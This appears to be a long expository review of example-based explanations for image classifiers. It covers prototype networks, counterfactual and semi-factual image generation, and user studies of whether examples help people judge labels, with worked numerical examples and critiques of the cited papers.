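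With the same underlying ConvNeXt-Tiny network, OPAL was more accurate than an ordinary classifier on birds (85.6% against 84.2%), cars (90.3% against 87.8%), pets, dog breeds and flowers. It was slightly less accurate on ImageNet (76.1% against 76.7%).

Carretero and colleagues also report two automatic measures of prototype quality on birds. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same annotated part in different images, and stability measures whether it still matches that part when noise is added. LucidPPN, in the table below, is a 2025 network that separates colour from shape and relies on a second model to find the parts.

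| Network | Accuracy, birds | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIPNet | 84.3% | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 50.5 | 75.9 |

Some of these figures come from earlier publications, so small differences mean little. Later networks clearly improve on ProtoPNet, but none scores best on every measure. Accuracy is a poor predictor of consistency and stability. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition between channels and the step that picks each channel's highest value, accuracy on birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

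With the competition, the five prototypes of a bird species nearly always peaked at five different places in an image, compared with only about two on average without it. But distinct peaks don't prove that the highlighted patches are right. Carretero and colleagues call each patch the exact evidence for its channel's score, yet they locate it by scaling up the grid, as ProtoPNet does, and don't report what happens when the pixels outside the patch change.

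### Why the evidence comes from birds and cars

Neither Schlinge and colleagues nor Carretero and colleagues tested a prototype network on CIFAR-10. Both groups computed the measures of consistency only on birds, because these measures require photographs with labelled parts. Both also cropped the bird photographs to the bird before training, and Schlinge and colleagues did the same for cars. Cropping removes much of the background that a prototype could wrongly respond to, so the networks may do worse on uncropped photographs.

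Prototype parts would also be hard to use on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 turns a 224-pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, but it would reduce a 32-pixel one to a single cell, leaving no parts to compare. A network adapted to small images might keep a 4 by 4 grid, but each cell would represent only 8 by 8 pixels. Experiments with people, such as the HIVE study of prototype networks, therefore need larger photographs.

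## Producing images that would change the prediction

Methods that use similar, influential or prototypical images all explain our cat's label by showing other photographs. Someone who wants to know whether the flattened ears or the grass led the network to output "dog" needs a picture of the same cat with something changed so that the network outputs "cat".

### The nearest image with another label

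In 2017 Wachter and colleagues stated the task as an optimization problem. Choose a target class $t$, here "cat", and find

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = t,$$

where $h$ gives the network's label and $d$ is a distance. Unlike in the definition for natural examples, $x'$ can be any image at all and need not come from the training set.

Take a linear classifier with two inputs, weights $w = (2,-1)$ and bias $-1$, which outputs "dog" when the score is positive. The input $(2,1)$ scores $2 \times 2 - 1 - 1 = 2$. The shortest way to the boundary, where the score is zero, runs straight along the weights:

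$$x - \frac{\text{score}}{\|w\|^2}\,w = (2,1) - \frac{2}{5}(2,-1) = (1.2,\,1.4).$$

The distance is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89, and the slightest step beyond that point gives "cat". So the label would have changed if the first input had been a little over 0.8 lower and the second a little over 0.4 higher.

The answer depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the absolute changes instead, the nearest boundary point is $(1,1)$, with a total change of 1 compared with 1.2 for the other point. This explanation is simpler because only one input changes, but it doesn't show that the second input also matters.

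A deep network's decision boundary is curved, and no formula gives the point on it nearest to a given image. Programs search for that point by following gradients, adjusting the image while keeping the weights fixed, and may find a point that isn't the nearest.

### Why the nearest image is usually useless

Now suppose the inputs are the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, scaled from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier has a weight of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ on each. It gives our cat a score of 2 for "dog". The same formula flips the label by changing every number by $0.2/30.72$, or about 0.0065. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels that a screen can show, which is too small a change to see.

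Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterFlow* that the definition above describes an adversarial example. Deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which change the label without visibly changing the image. An adversarial image is perfectly faithful, since the network does change its label. But a person sees two identical-looking cats with different labels and learns nothing about ears or grass. Researchers therefore add constraints to help the reader, and these can make the explanation less faithful.

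### What the added constraints cost

The main constraint is realism. Sevellec and colleagues adopt a version that requires $q_t(x') \ge \varepsilon$, where $q_t$ is the probability density of real images of the target class. Nobody knows this density, so in practice researchers replace it with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

The generative model may add features that the classifier never used. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by their ears alone. In photographs, pricked ears come with whiskers and slit pupils, so a generative model trained on photographs will tend to add all three, and the reader will conclude that all three mattered to the classifier.

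The constraint can also exclude the most revealing image. Suppose a network outputs "cat" for any animal on a sofa. For a dog on grass, the best counterfactual would be the same dog on a sofa. The constraint rules this out because it isn't a plausible photograph of a cat, so the generator has to produce an image of a cat instead. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the features the network uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't.

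Requiring images to be realistic doesn't rule out adversarial changes, because, as Bender and colleagues note, a classifier's output can also jump erratically between one realistic image and the next. They train a second, smoother network to imitate the classifier and follow the second network's gradients, while checking the label with the original. This should favour changes that affect the classifier consistently, but it also steers the search away from the abrupt jumps, which are part of the classifier's behaviour too.

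Another constraint is sparsity, which limits how many features change. Programs enforce it by penalising the sum of absolute changes, as in the $(1,1)$ example, or by restoring the original pixels in parts of the image. Bender and colleagues give the example of a portrait on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand than a fainter one spread over unrelated pixels, even if the fainter one is smaller overall. However, a method that restores most of the image cannot easily show that the classifier relies on something global, such as the lighting.

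A single counterfactual also shows only one way to change the prediction. In an illustration by Bender and colleagues, a classifier stops outputting "blond" when the hair gets darker, but also when the person gains a beard. The beard is much more useful for an engineer to know about. Their method therefore blocks changes that earlier counterfactuals made.

### Retrieving a real photograph

The easiest way to get a realistic image is to search the training set for the nearest image that the network puts in another class, known as the nearest unlike neighbour. The search is the same as for similar examples, except that the class must differ. This class should be the network's prediction, not the dataset label, because a dog mislabelled as a cat is still on the dog side of the boundary if the network classifies it as a dog.

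A real image retrieved from a dataset has no artifacts from a generator, but it usually differs from the query in too many ways to show which difference changed the prediction. Poché and colleagues cite Keane's remark that good natural counterfactuals are hard to find because datasets contain too few images close to any given query. Retrieval therefore works best on dense datasets of simple images, such as MNIST.

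### Moving through a generator's latent space

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. The space of these lists is called the latent space. Small changes to a list tend to change the slant of a digit or the shape of a shoe in the rebuilt image instead of adding noise to the pixels.

In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), this idea became a method called ABELE, which returns both images with the same label as the query and images with other labels. For our cat, it would work as follows:

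1. Encode the cat as 16 numbers, the length used for CIFAR-10.
2. Generate many nearby lists, and discard any that a third network, the discriminator, judges unlike the lists of real images.
3. Decode the remaining lists and let the classifier label the resulting images.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts these labels from the 16 numbers. The branch that our cat follows gives a rule for "dog", such as "number 3 is above 0.2 and number 11 is below 1". The rules for other labels that break the fewest of these conditions are the counterfactual rules.
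5. Generate new lists that satisfy the rules and decode them. Images that follow the "dog" rule are exemplars, and images that follow a counterfactual rule are counter-exemplars.

This worked well for handwritten digits, where exemplars and counter-exemplars are more informative together than alone. Guidotti and colleagues explained a 9 with exemplars that looked much like a 4 but kept the top of the loop closed. A counter-exemplar had a gap in the loop, and the classifier labelled it a 4.

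There is much less evidence for photographs. Guidotti and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they show no explanations for CIFAR-10. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 had a typical error of 20 per pixel value on its training images and 45 on other images. If the scale runs from 0 to 255, as seems likely, the second error is about 18% of the range, and the autoencoder would probably lose details such as flattened ears. ABELE's decision tree matched a random forest's labels more often than the simple model in LIME, a popular heatmap method, but LIME's model was slightly better at matching a deep network's labels. These figures measure agreement on generated images, and nobody tested the explanations on people.

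Anyone who uses an autoencoder to produce these images should first encode and decode the query image and check that the network gives the result the same label. If the network mislabels a photo of a cat but labels the reconstruction "cat", the method is explaining the label of the reconstruction, not that of the original photo.

*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) introduces PIECE, which starts from the classifier's last embedding of the image. For each number in the embedding, PIECE works out which values are usual among training images that the network labels "cat". If our cat's value would occur less than 5% of the time in that class, PIECE treats it as exceptional and replaces it with the class average, provided this raises the score for "cat". PIECE then uses a generator to find an image whose embedding matches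 the edited one.

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 163 MNIST images and 60 CIFAR-10 images. It came first on every measure of plausibility, although one of its leads on CIFAR-10 was not statistically significant. Some of these leads follow from how the methods are designed. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's confidence averaged 0.96 for PIECE's images and 0.61 and 0.45 for those of its two rivals, but the rivals stop as soon as the label changes, when confidence is bound to be low. In a test on MNIST that depends less on the design, Kenny and Keane trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the generated digits alone. It reached 69% of its normal accuracy with PIECE's digits, compared with 35% to 44% with those of four other methods. PIECE's images therefore look like the intended digits. But because PIECE normalises every exceptional value that counts against the target class, it may change much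 more than is needed to change the label.

### Editing with a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce the most convincing photographic images. They learn to turn noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, one adds noise to the query image until only its rough structure remains. The model then removes the noise, and at each step the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class. This is slow because the gradient has to be calculated repeatedly.

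Following an ordinary classifier's gradients may produce an adversarial image, because those gradients look like noise. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. At each step, their method follows the second classifier's gradient, adjusted to lie within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier being explained. They say the results have all the desired properties of counterfactuals.

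In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested the method on ImageNet. In the main comparison, they edited photographs of six classes towards a similar class, such as from cheetah to leopard. They checked how often the classifier being explained output the target class, and how often other networks did. They also included an untrained network with random weights. The table shows results for four of the seven classifiers, with Swin-L, an accurate network, used to judge the edits. The last column shows results without the helper, calculated by subtracting the drops that Väth and colleagues report from removing it.

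| Classifier explained | Outputs the target class | Swin-L outputs it too | Swin-L, without the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66% | 65% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 39% | 10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 54% | 20% |
| Random weights | 0% | 14% | 0% |

Most of the edits changed the label assigned by the classifier that guided them, but often not the label assigned by another network. Väth and colleagues regard the images that changed only the first label as adversarial examples. They blame the classifiers rather than the method, because they think the images show that the classifiers rely on features that aren't essential to the class. They argue that this should lower people's trust in the classifiers.

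The last row is the most worrying. The random network had learned nothing about leopards, yet Swin-L classified some of the images made to explain it as the target class. This no longer happened without the helper, so the visible leopard features must have come from the helper and the diffusion model.

Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any image that doesn't change the explained classifier's label. This excludes the random network's images, since that network never output the target class. It would not exclude an image in which the helper adds visible spots while an invisible perturbation changes the classifier's label, and the reader would then attribute the change to the spots. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a way to do without the helper by using a heatmap to choose the region to edit. That removes one source of foreign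 features, but the diffusion model remains as another.

CounterFlow is faster because it learns to turn an image of one class directly into an image of another. Sevellec and colleagues pair each training image with a similar one from the target class and train a network to transform the first into the second. Their examples for CIFAR-10 keep an object's colour and orientation. However, the pairs come from a separate autoencoder, and the classifier only sorts the images into classes and adds a term to the training loss. Much of each edit may therefore reflect how the two classes differ in the dataset rather than what the classifier uses.

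### Starting from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to keep the classifier in control. The last layer of an ordinary network is linear, so in the space of last embeddings the boundary between two classes is flat, and the formula from the two-input example applies. Let $w$ be the difference between the weights of the two classes, $b$ the difference between their biases, and $z$ the embedding of the query. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves along the line

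$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by $\|w\|$ only once, which would put the point in the wrong place. At $k = 0.5$ the point lies on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it is the mirror image of the query. In our example these points are $(1.2, 1.4)$ and $(0.4, 1.8)$, and the score at the second is $-2$, the negative of the query's score. With more than two classes, the other scores interfere, so the method has to search for the mirror point numerically.

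A decoder then turns each $z_k$ into an image, so the user can see how the image changes as $k$ rises. The embedding specifies where the image should lie in the embedding space, but it doesn't fully determine the image's appearance, because a classifier discards much of the detail in a photograph. For larger images, Chowdhury and colleagues had to pass features from earlier layers to the decoder to avoid blurred results. The decoder is also trained against a discriminator to produce realistic images, and this can also lead it to add features that the classifier doesn't use.

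### Measuring whether a counterfactual is any good

Validity is the share of generated images that the network puts in the target class. Proximity is the distance between a generated image and the query, measured in pixels or in another network's features. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the embeddings of a set of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. Because FID is computed over the whole set, it can't show whether a single image is realistic.

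Chowdhury and colleagues tested Mirror-CFE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, blood cells and celebrity faces, but not on CIFAR-10. They also blurred the generated images slightly and measured validity again, since blurring should destroy invisible perturbations. Some of their MNIST results are below.

| Method | Validity | Validity after blurring | Pixel distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.96 |
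| CEM | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 2.71 |
| C3LT | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 8.95 |
| Mirror-CFE, first image with the new label | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 3.25 |
| Mirror-CFE, mirror point | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 3.20 |

REVISE has the best scores for proximity and realism, but 98% of its images are not counterfactuals. A method that returned the query image unchanged would score even better on both, so neither score means much unless the images are also valid counterfactuals.

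Mirror-CFE does well on all these measures. On the faces, its validity was 0.94 before blurring and 0.87 after. For Fashion-MNIST and blood cells, the first images with the new label scored 0.99 before and after blurring. But Chowdhury and colleagues show four of these first images and call three of them adversarial. A method can evidently score well on validity, proximity and the blur test while showing a change that means nothing to a person.

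The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose a network outputs "dog" for any animal on grass, and a generator gives our cat pricked ears while turning the grass into carpet. The result is valid, close to the query and realistic, and it contains no adversarial noise that blurring could expose. The reader notices the ears and wrongly concludes that they changed the prediction, when the change of background did.

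None of these measures tests faithfulness. Chowdhury and colleagues measure it by comparing the classifier's confidence on each image with the confidence the image was meant to produce, and the two differ by less than 3 percentage points on average. But they trained the decoder to make this difference small, and they report the figure only for their own method. The small difference confirms that the images have the intended effect on the classifier, but it doesn't show which of the visible changes caused that effect.

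*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) lists three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The image must be realistic, its close neighbours must also get the new label, and the change must point straight across the boundary. The third condition is not enough on its own, since the invisible perturbation of our cat meets it exactly. Because the conditions can't be checked directly, the paper measures how often counterfactuals that change the original network's label also change the label from a retrained copy. This test should catch perturbations that depend on one network's exact weights, but it would miss the pricked ears, because a network retrained on the same data would probably also rely on grass. It would also penalise a correct explanation of a quirk that only the original network has.

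Another simple test is to undo the visible changes one at a time. If the classifier labels our cat a "dog" again when the carpet becomes grass again, but not when the ears flatten, then the background mattered and the ears didn't. The restored patches should blend in, since a clumsy edit can change the label by itself.

### Semi-factual images

Semi-factual images keep their label despite a large change, and the useful ones lie close to the decision boundary. Poché and colleagues describe a method called KLEOR, which finds such images in the training set by looking for those that share the query's label and lie between the query and its nearest unlike neighbour. They warn that a line between a semi-factual and a counterfactual may cross the boundary several times, so the pair can make the boundary look simpler than it is.

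PIECE can also generate semi-factuals by replacing the exceptional values one by one, starting with the most exceptional, and stopping just before the label would change. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), an earlier version retrieved the training image closest to the edited embedding instead of generating one.

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 60 MNIST digits that the network had classified correctly. They scored each semi-factual by its pixel distance from the query, with larger distances counting as better. PIECE's images were farther from the query than those of two methods that take the shortest route to the decision boundary. This comparison favors PIECE, since the other two methods are designed to make small changes, but PIECE also scored higher when Kenny and Keane allowed all three methods to move equally far in the embedding. Some measures of plausibility got worse as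 PIECE's changes grew.

Pixel distance is a crude measure of how good a semi-factual is. Shifting a digit three pixels to the left changes many pixels but tells the reader very little. Closeness to the decision boundary, which Poché and colleagues propose to measure, would be a better measure.

Kenny and Keane suggest that semi-factuals could convince people that a classification is definitely correct. That would be harmful if the classification were wrong. For our cat, a semi-factual is more useful for diagnosing the error. If the network still outputs "dog" after we prick up the ears and add long whiskers, an engineer can stop looking at the head and start changing the background.

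## Testing whether examples help people

To find out whether examples would help a person notice that our cat is not a dog, researchers have to show people examples and give them a task, because no automatic test can show this.

### Four tasks

Most studies use one of four tasks. With our cat as the query image, they would go like this.

| Task | Question to the participant | What a good score suggests | How a poor explanation can still do well |
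|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a preference | Which of these explanations is better? | People like the explanation | It looks convincing |
| Predicting the output | Which label did the network give? | People can anticipate the network | The examples give the label away |
| Judging the output | The network's label is "dog". Is that right? | People know when to rely on the network | Most labels are right and people accept them all |
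| Classifying with help | What animal is this? | The person and the network do well together | The network is accurate and people copy it |

Examples that help people with one task can make them worse at another. Eight photographs of dogs make it easy to guess that the network's output was "dog", but they may also make it harder to notice that the image it classified shows a cat.

In the third task, someone who rejects the label "dog" for a picture of a cat has not, strictly, classified the picture, although papers often describe the task as classification by a "human-AI team". Rejecting a label identifies the right one when there are only two classes, but leaves 999 possible labels when there are a thousand.

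### What people like

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which style of explanation they preferred. Participants compared methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. They preferred examples for everything except judging the sentiment of a text, where they preferred to see the important words highlighted.

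A designer can therefore expect users to like examples, but not necessarily to learn from them. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the case of a classifier that recognises bullmastiffs, a breed of guard dog. People who know little about dogs may rate an explanation that highlights general dog features above one that shows what distinguishes a bullmastiff.

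Preference did not match performance in an experiment by Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), reported in *Responsibility*. They showed each of 300 Mechanical Turk workers two of six kinds of explanation for a network that sorted photographs into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. After five practice images, the workers had to guess the network's label for five more. GradCAM, a heatmap method, was the most popular, with 59 votes, but the people who preferred it guessed correctly only 47% of the time. Those who preferred the nearest training image (51 votes) were right 82% of the time. The exact vote shares are uncertain because the paper reports 75 viewers per method, whereas 300 people each seeing two of six methods would give 100.

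People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in all. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 after the task, but at 3.5 once they had seen their scores. They also said they would use a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk settings and 10.9 in high-risk ones.

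Confidence is weak evidence for a similar reason. Ten convincing dogs can make a person surer of the label "dog" whatever the animal is.

### Accepting more labels, right and wrong

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and people must accept or reject each label. Without examples, they accept 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Examples raise these rates to 95% and 80%.

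| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Labels judged correctly, out of 100 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

Accuracy is the same, but people now accept 16 errors where they accepted 12. The gap between the two acceptance rates has also halved, from 30 points to 15, so people have become worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. (Someone who accepted all 100 labels without looking at the images would also judge 80 correctly.)

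People accept four more wrong labels but reject four fewer right ones. That trade-off may be acceptable when sorting holiday photographs. For a doctor checking moles, though, accepting a wrong label could mean missing a cancer, while rejecting a right one may only lead to a second look.

More generally, let examples raise the acceptance of right labels by $r$ and of wrong labels by $w$. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the share of labels that people judge correctly changes by

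$$a\,r - (1-a)\,w.$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $w = 0.20$, the examples don't change people's accuracy when $a = 0.8$. If half the labels in the test were wrong, accuracy would fall from 65% to 57.5%. If only 5% were wrong, it would rise from 87.5% to 91.25%. An experimenter could therefore find the same examples harmful, useless or helpful just by changing the share of wrong labels in the test. Studies should report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels separately.

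### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) includes enough detail to check for this problem. The study recruited laypeople online and kept the results of the 320 who passed some easy check questions. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the others judged labels for Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and another also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Three other groups each saw one kind of heatmap instead of the training images. Two of these kinds, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, highlight pixels that influenced the network's prediction. The third highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

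Each group had 30 to 35 people, and each person judged 30 test images. The table covers the unaltered photographs, half of which the network had labelled wrongly.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
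| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Most prominent object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |

On ImageNet, people shown the neighbours accepted more right labels and fewer wrong ones. On Dogs, they accepted more of both, as in the invented example. Bansal and colleagues had reported the same tendency in 2020 for explanations of text classifiers. People shown the dog heatmap that did not depend on the classifier accepted the fewest wrong labels, but mainly because they rejected more labels, both right and wrong.

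Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated how people would do on a realistic mix of images, by weighting their results by how often each type of image occurs. On this measure, people shown neighbours did best on Dogs too, judging 82.9% of labels correctly. A simple rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%, and people who saw only the label and confidence did worse than the rule.

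The reversal comes from the easy images, the roughly 71% of dog photographs that the network labels correctly and with high confidence. Neighbours raised acceptance of those labels from 86.7% to 97.5%, which alone adds more than seven points to the weighted accuracy. At all three levels of difficulty, people shown neighbours caught fewer wrong labels than people who weren't. The lead over the confidence rule is also uncertain, because the weighted figures leave out about a fifth of the images, those with certain intermediate confidences, while the rule's score covers all of them.

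Neighbours help people catch an error when people can see the difference between the predicted class and the true one. This explains why neighbours exposed errors on ImageNet but not on Dogs. In one ImageNet example, the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours show lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater visibly lacks. When the network confuses a Gordon setter with a mountain dog, the neighbours come from a breed that looks almost the same to a layperson, so three similar dogs seem to confirm the label.

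### Choosing examples that expose an error

An ordinary neighbour search can hide this difference. If a network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 7, a search within the predicted class returns the 7s that most resemble that 4.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried showing more typical images instead. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, so that their English-speaking participants would have no prior knowledge of them. Their method builds a typical picture of each digit by taking the median of every pixel across the class. It then uses two attribution methods to find the parts of the digit that matter, and shows the three training images that best match the typical picture in those parts.

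They randomly assigned 98 participants to see either these images or three ordinary neighbours. Each participant judged 36 labels, half of them wrong.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right labels, out of 5 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Agreement with wrong labels, out of 5 | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Labels misjudged | 21% | 17% |
| Time per label | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

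(The remaining judgements were presumably in the middle of the scale.) Typical neighbours therefore made people more doubtful of wrong labels but not of right ones, which is the desired effect and the opposite of the trust problem.

Participants did not rate the typical neighbours as more helpful, and the two groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. Both groups rated the helpfulness of explanations at 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5 when the label was wrong, compared with 4.3 or more when it was right. A team that chose between these methods based on user ratings would have missed the improvement.

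The gain in usefulness may come with a loss of faithfulness. The typical neighbours were farther from the query image than the ordinary ones, and the formula that ranks them does not include the query. Unless the method first selects a shortlist of neighbours, every digit that the network labels 4 will get the same three images. These images are closer to prototypes, and they show what a 4 should look like rather than why the network labelled this particular image a 4.

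Another approach is to mark what the classifier matched. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) starts from a photograph of an ibex that a neighbour vote labelled "parachute" because both the ibex and the parachutes were in front of a cloudy sky. The paper's two classifiers take the 50 nearest training images, divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid, and re-rank the 50 by the five best-matching pairs of patches. The top 20 then vote. The explanation shows at most five of these images with the matched patches outlined, so a reader can see whether the match involved the animal or the sky. The outlines are faithful to the ranking step because the same patches determined the ranking.

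Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested six kinds of explanation on ImageNet and on a dataset of 200 bird species. They analysed 354 submissions for ImageNet and 355 for the birds, about 60 for each kind of explanation on each dataset. Each participant judged 30 labels from a pool in which half were wrong. They report that matched patches were more useful than ordinary neighbours and helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other explanation tested.

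The groups judged different errors, because each classifier had its own sample of 300 right and 300 wrong labels. This weakens the comparison, since a patch-matching classifier may make errors that are easier to spot. The participants were also unusually careful, since anyone who missed even one question in a preliminary test could not take part.

The same study found that people and a classifier together can be more accurate than either alone when the classifier labels the images it is confident about and people label the rest. The examples may not explain all of this gain. In the earlier ImageNet experiment, people who saw only the label and confidence reached a weighted accuracy of 84.8%, four points above the automatic confidence rule.

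More recently, *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposed showing people how to get from an example to the case in question. The idea comes from estate agents, who estimate a house's price from similar houses and adjust for the differences. In one of the paper's examples, a similar house sold for \$600,000. Matching its living area to that of the house being priced takes off \$76,800, improving its condition by a grade adds \$2,800, and moving it 0.05 miles closer to the city centre adds \$44,800. The adjusted price is about \$570,700. The adjustments follow the model's own predictions, so a user can question each of them, such as the large premium for a small change in distance.

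Zhang and colleagues report that people estimated the true value most accurately, and with the narrowest ranges of uncertainty, when they saw these step-by-step adjustments rather than unadjusted examples or either of two simpler linear methods. In an earlier study with 25 students, however, some found the steps overwhelming, and one stopped looking at them after a few practice cases convinced him that the prices were right.

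All of this work used tables of data, such as house prices, salaries and energy use. A photograph has no "ear shape" column to adjust separately. The nearest equivalent is a series of generated images that changes one visible feature at a time, though the generator may change others too.

### Prototype networks

The HIVE studies are the main test of prototype networks on people. They compared two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. ProtoTree passes an image down a tree, checking at each branch whether a prototype is present. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions. Each study had 50 participants.

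In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. Kim, Meister and colleagues used bird species and hid the species names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

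| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

The methods rank differently on the two tasks. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between right and wrong predictions in the first task, while GradCAM did best by far in the second. GradCAM's lead is less meaningful than it seems, though. When the network was wrong, people using GradCAM picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about chance, but 53.6% could tell which class the network had chosen. They had learned to recognise the network's choice rather than the correct class. The prototype networks were not tested on this harder version of the task.

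Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, which is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't establish that the explanations were the cause. The studies had no group without explanations, because people with neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Perhaps people tend to say yes when someone asks them whether a computer is right.

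Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was practically zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was not statistically significant, but the reported p-values imply that it was calculated from only about ten values, too few to conclude that the ratings and scores are unrelated.

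*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to asking people in these studies for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. It also criticises HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and splitting the prototypes by class, although the network uses those scores to compare classes. The second objection is serious, because people can't tell which matches counted most without the scores. But a full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. Even the simplified version took participants 13.6 minutes on average, twice as long as GradCAM, so the full one might well have been too much for them.

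### A second network in place of the participant

Studies with people are slow, so Khadivpour and colleagues tried using a neural network in place of human participants. They worked with CIFAR-10 and a classifier that was about 60% accurate. They trained a second, smaller network to predict whether the classifier's label for an image was right, and gave it a training image as an explanation. If the explanation made the second network more accurate, they took this as a sign that the explanation might also help a person.

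The study compared three ways of choosing the training image. The first used the influence function, and the second chose the image in the predicted class whose pixels were closest to the query image's. The third was the study's own method, Responsibility. It records how much each training image changes each weight during training, then finds the weight that responds most strongly to the query image and shows the training image that changed that weight most.

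The table shows these results alongside those of the 300 workers. For the workers, each method's score is an average over all the pairs of explanations that included it.

| Training image shown | Second network: right or wrong? | People: which label? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | not tested |
| Nearest by pixels | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| Influence function | 61.2% | 50.2% |
| Responsibility | 64.1% | 62.6% |

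Khadivpour and colleagues say their experiment with people seems to support using a second network as a stand-in for people, but the nearest image came last for the network and first for people. The experiments also used different photographs, classifiers and tasks, so even a matching order would have been weak support.

The task given to people has the leak mentioned earlier. The nearest image always came from the predicted class, so a participant who saw a dog only had to answer "dog". Khadivpour and colleagues acknowledge this and don't think the nearest images helped people understand the classifier. The test with the second network has a related problem. Without an explanation, that network was given only the query image and not the label it was supposed to check, so some of the gains with explanations may come from being given the label. A fairer baseline would have included the label.

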